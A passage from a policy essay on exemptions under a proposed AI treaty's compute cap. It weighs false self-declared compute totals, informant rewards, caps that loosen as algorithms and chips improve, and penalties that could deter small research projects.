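The student would fill in a short form and get a generous annual allowance. Covenant-72B would need 48 years' worth of that allowance, so its organisers would have to apply for approval in the ordinary way. This is the intended result, but Covenant-72B is weak by current standards, so someone who cares mostly about open research might reasonably think the cap is too low.

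### False totals, ageing caps and paperwork

The most serious problem with registration is that self-declared totals may be false. Inspectors could catch some large lies. To claim that Covenant-72B was within the cap, its organisers would have had to say that they trained its 72 billion parameters on only about 23 billion tokens, or a third of a token per parameter instead of the usual 20. A model trained on so little data would perform badly, and anyone could test whether it did.

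Small lies about compute are much harder to catch, and a project that used twice what it declared might show no obvious sign of it. This is tolerable if the cap is far below the level regulators fear, and here it is a hundred times below the treaty's ban. A secret, unregistered run is the greater danger, and no exemption can prevent that. Rewards for informants could help with both problems. Rahman recommends a programme like that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report violations 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. Such a programme would place little burden on honest small projects.

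A fixed cap also allows more capable models over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after four years 10^22 FLOP will achieve what 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP achieves now, which is more than Covenant-72B used. To allow no more capability than the cap does today, the regulator would have to lower it to about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The brain-tumour federation would still be 100 times below the lowered cap, but the student's single run would use all of it and Google's 80 runs would be well above it. Rahman assumes that progress would slow to 50% a year under the treaty. At that rate, the cap would only have to fall to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

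Leaving a compute cap unchanged would also hurt innocent users. The performance of AI chips per dollar has been rising by about 37% a year, so in four years a student with a fixed budget will be able to do three and a half times as much computing and will be closer to the cap. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions has had a similar effect. It dates from the early 1970s, when $10,000 was worth more than $70,000 in today's money, and it now catches many ordinary transactions. A compute cap should have a fixed review date, and projects that have already started should be able to finish under the old limit. When the regulator lowers the cap, it could also use tests of what a model can do to keep narrow medical models exempt.

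The third objection is that registration will deter small groups, though there is no good evidence on how many it would deter. The penalties probably matter more than the form. Under the RAISE Act, failing to file or to correct false information costs $1,000 a day, which a company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford. At that rate, a student project would owe $30,000 for a mistake that went unnoticed for a month. The draft treaty is harsher because it presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and above its limits is trying to create superintelligence, which would be a worry for a hobbyist who miscounted tokens.

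A first mistake should therefore lead to a correction, not a fine, unless the coordinator lied. Lawmakers could also exempt projects below 10^21 FLOP a year, a tenth of the cap, from filing the form. The brain-tumour federation, the student and even Google's current keyboards would then be exempt. Hiding a run of the size the treaty bans would take a thousand of these unregistered projects in one year, all secretly working on the same model.
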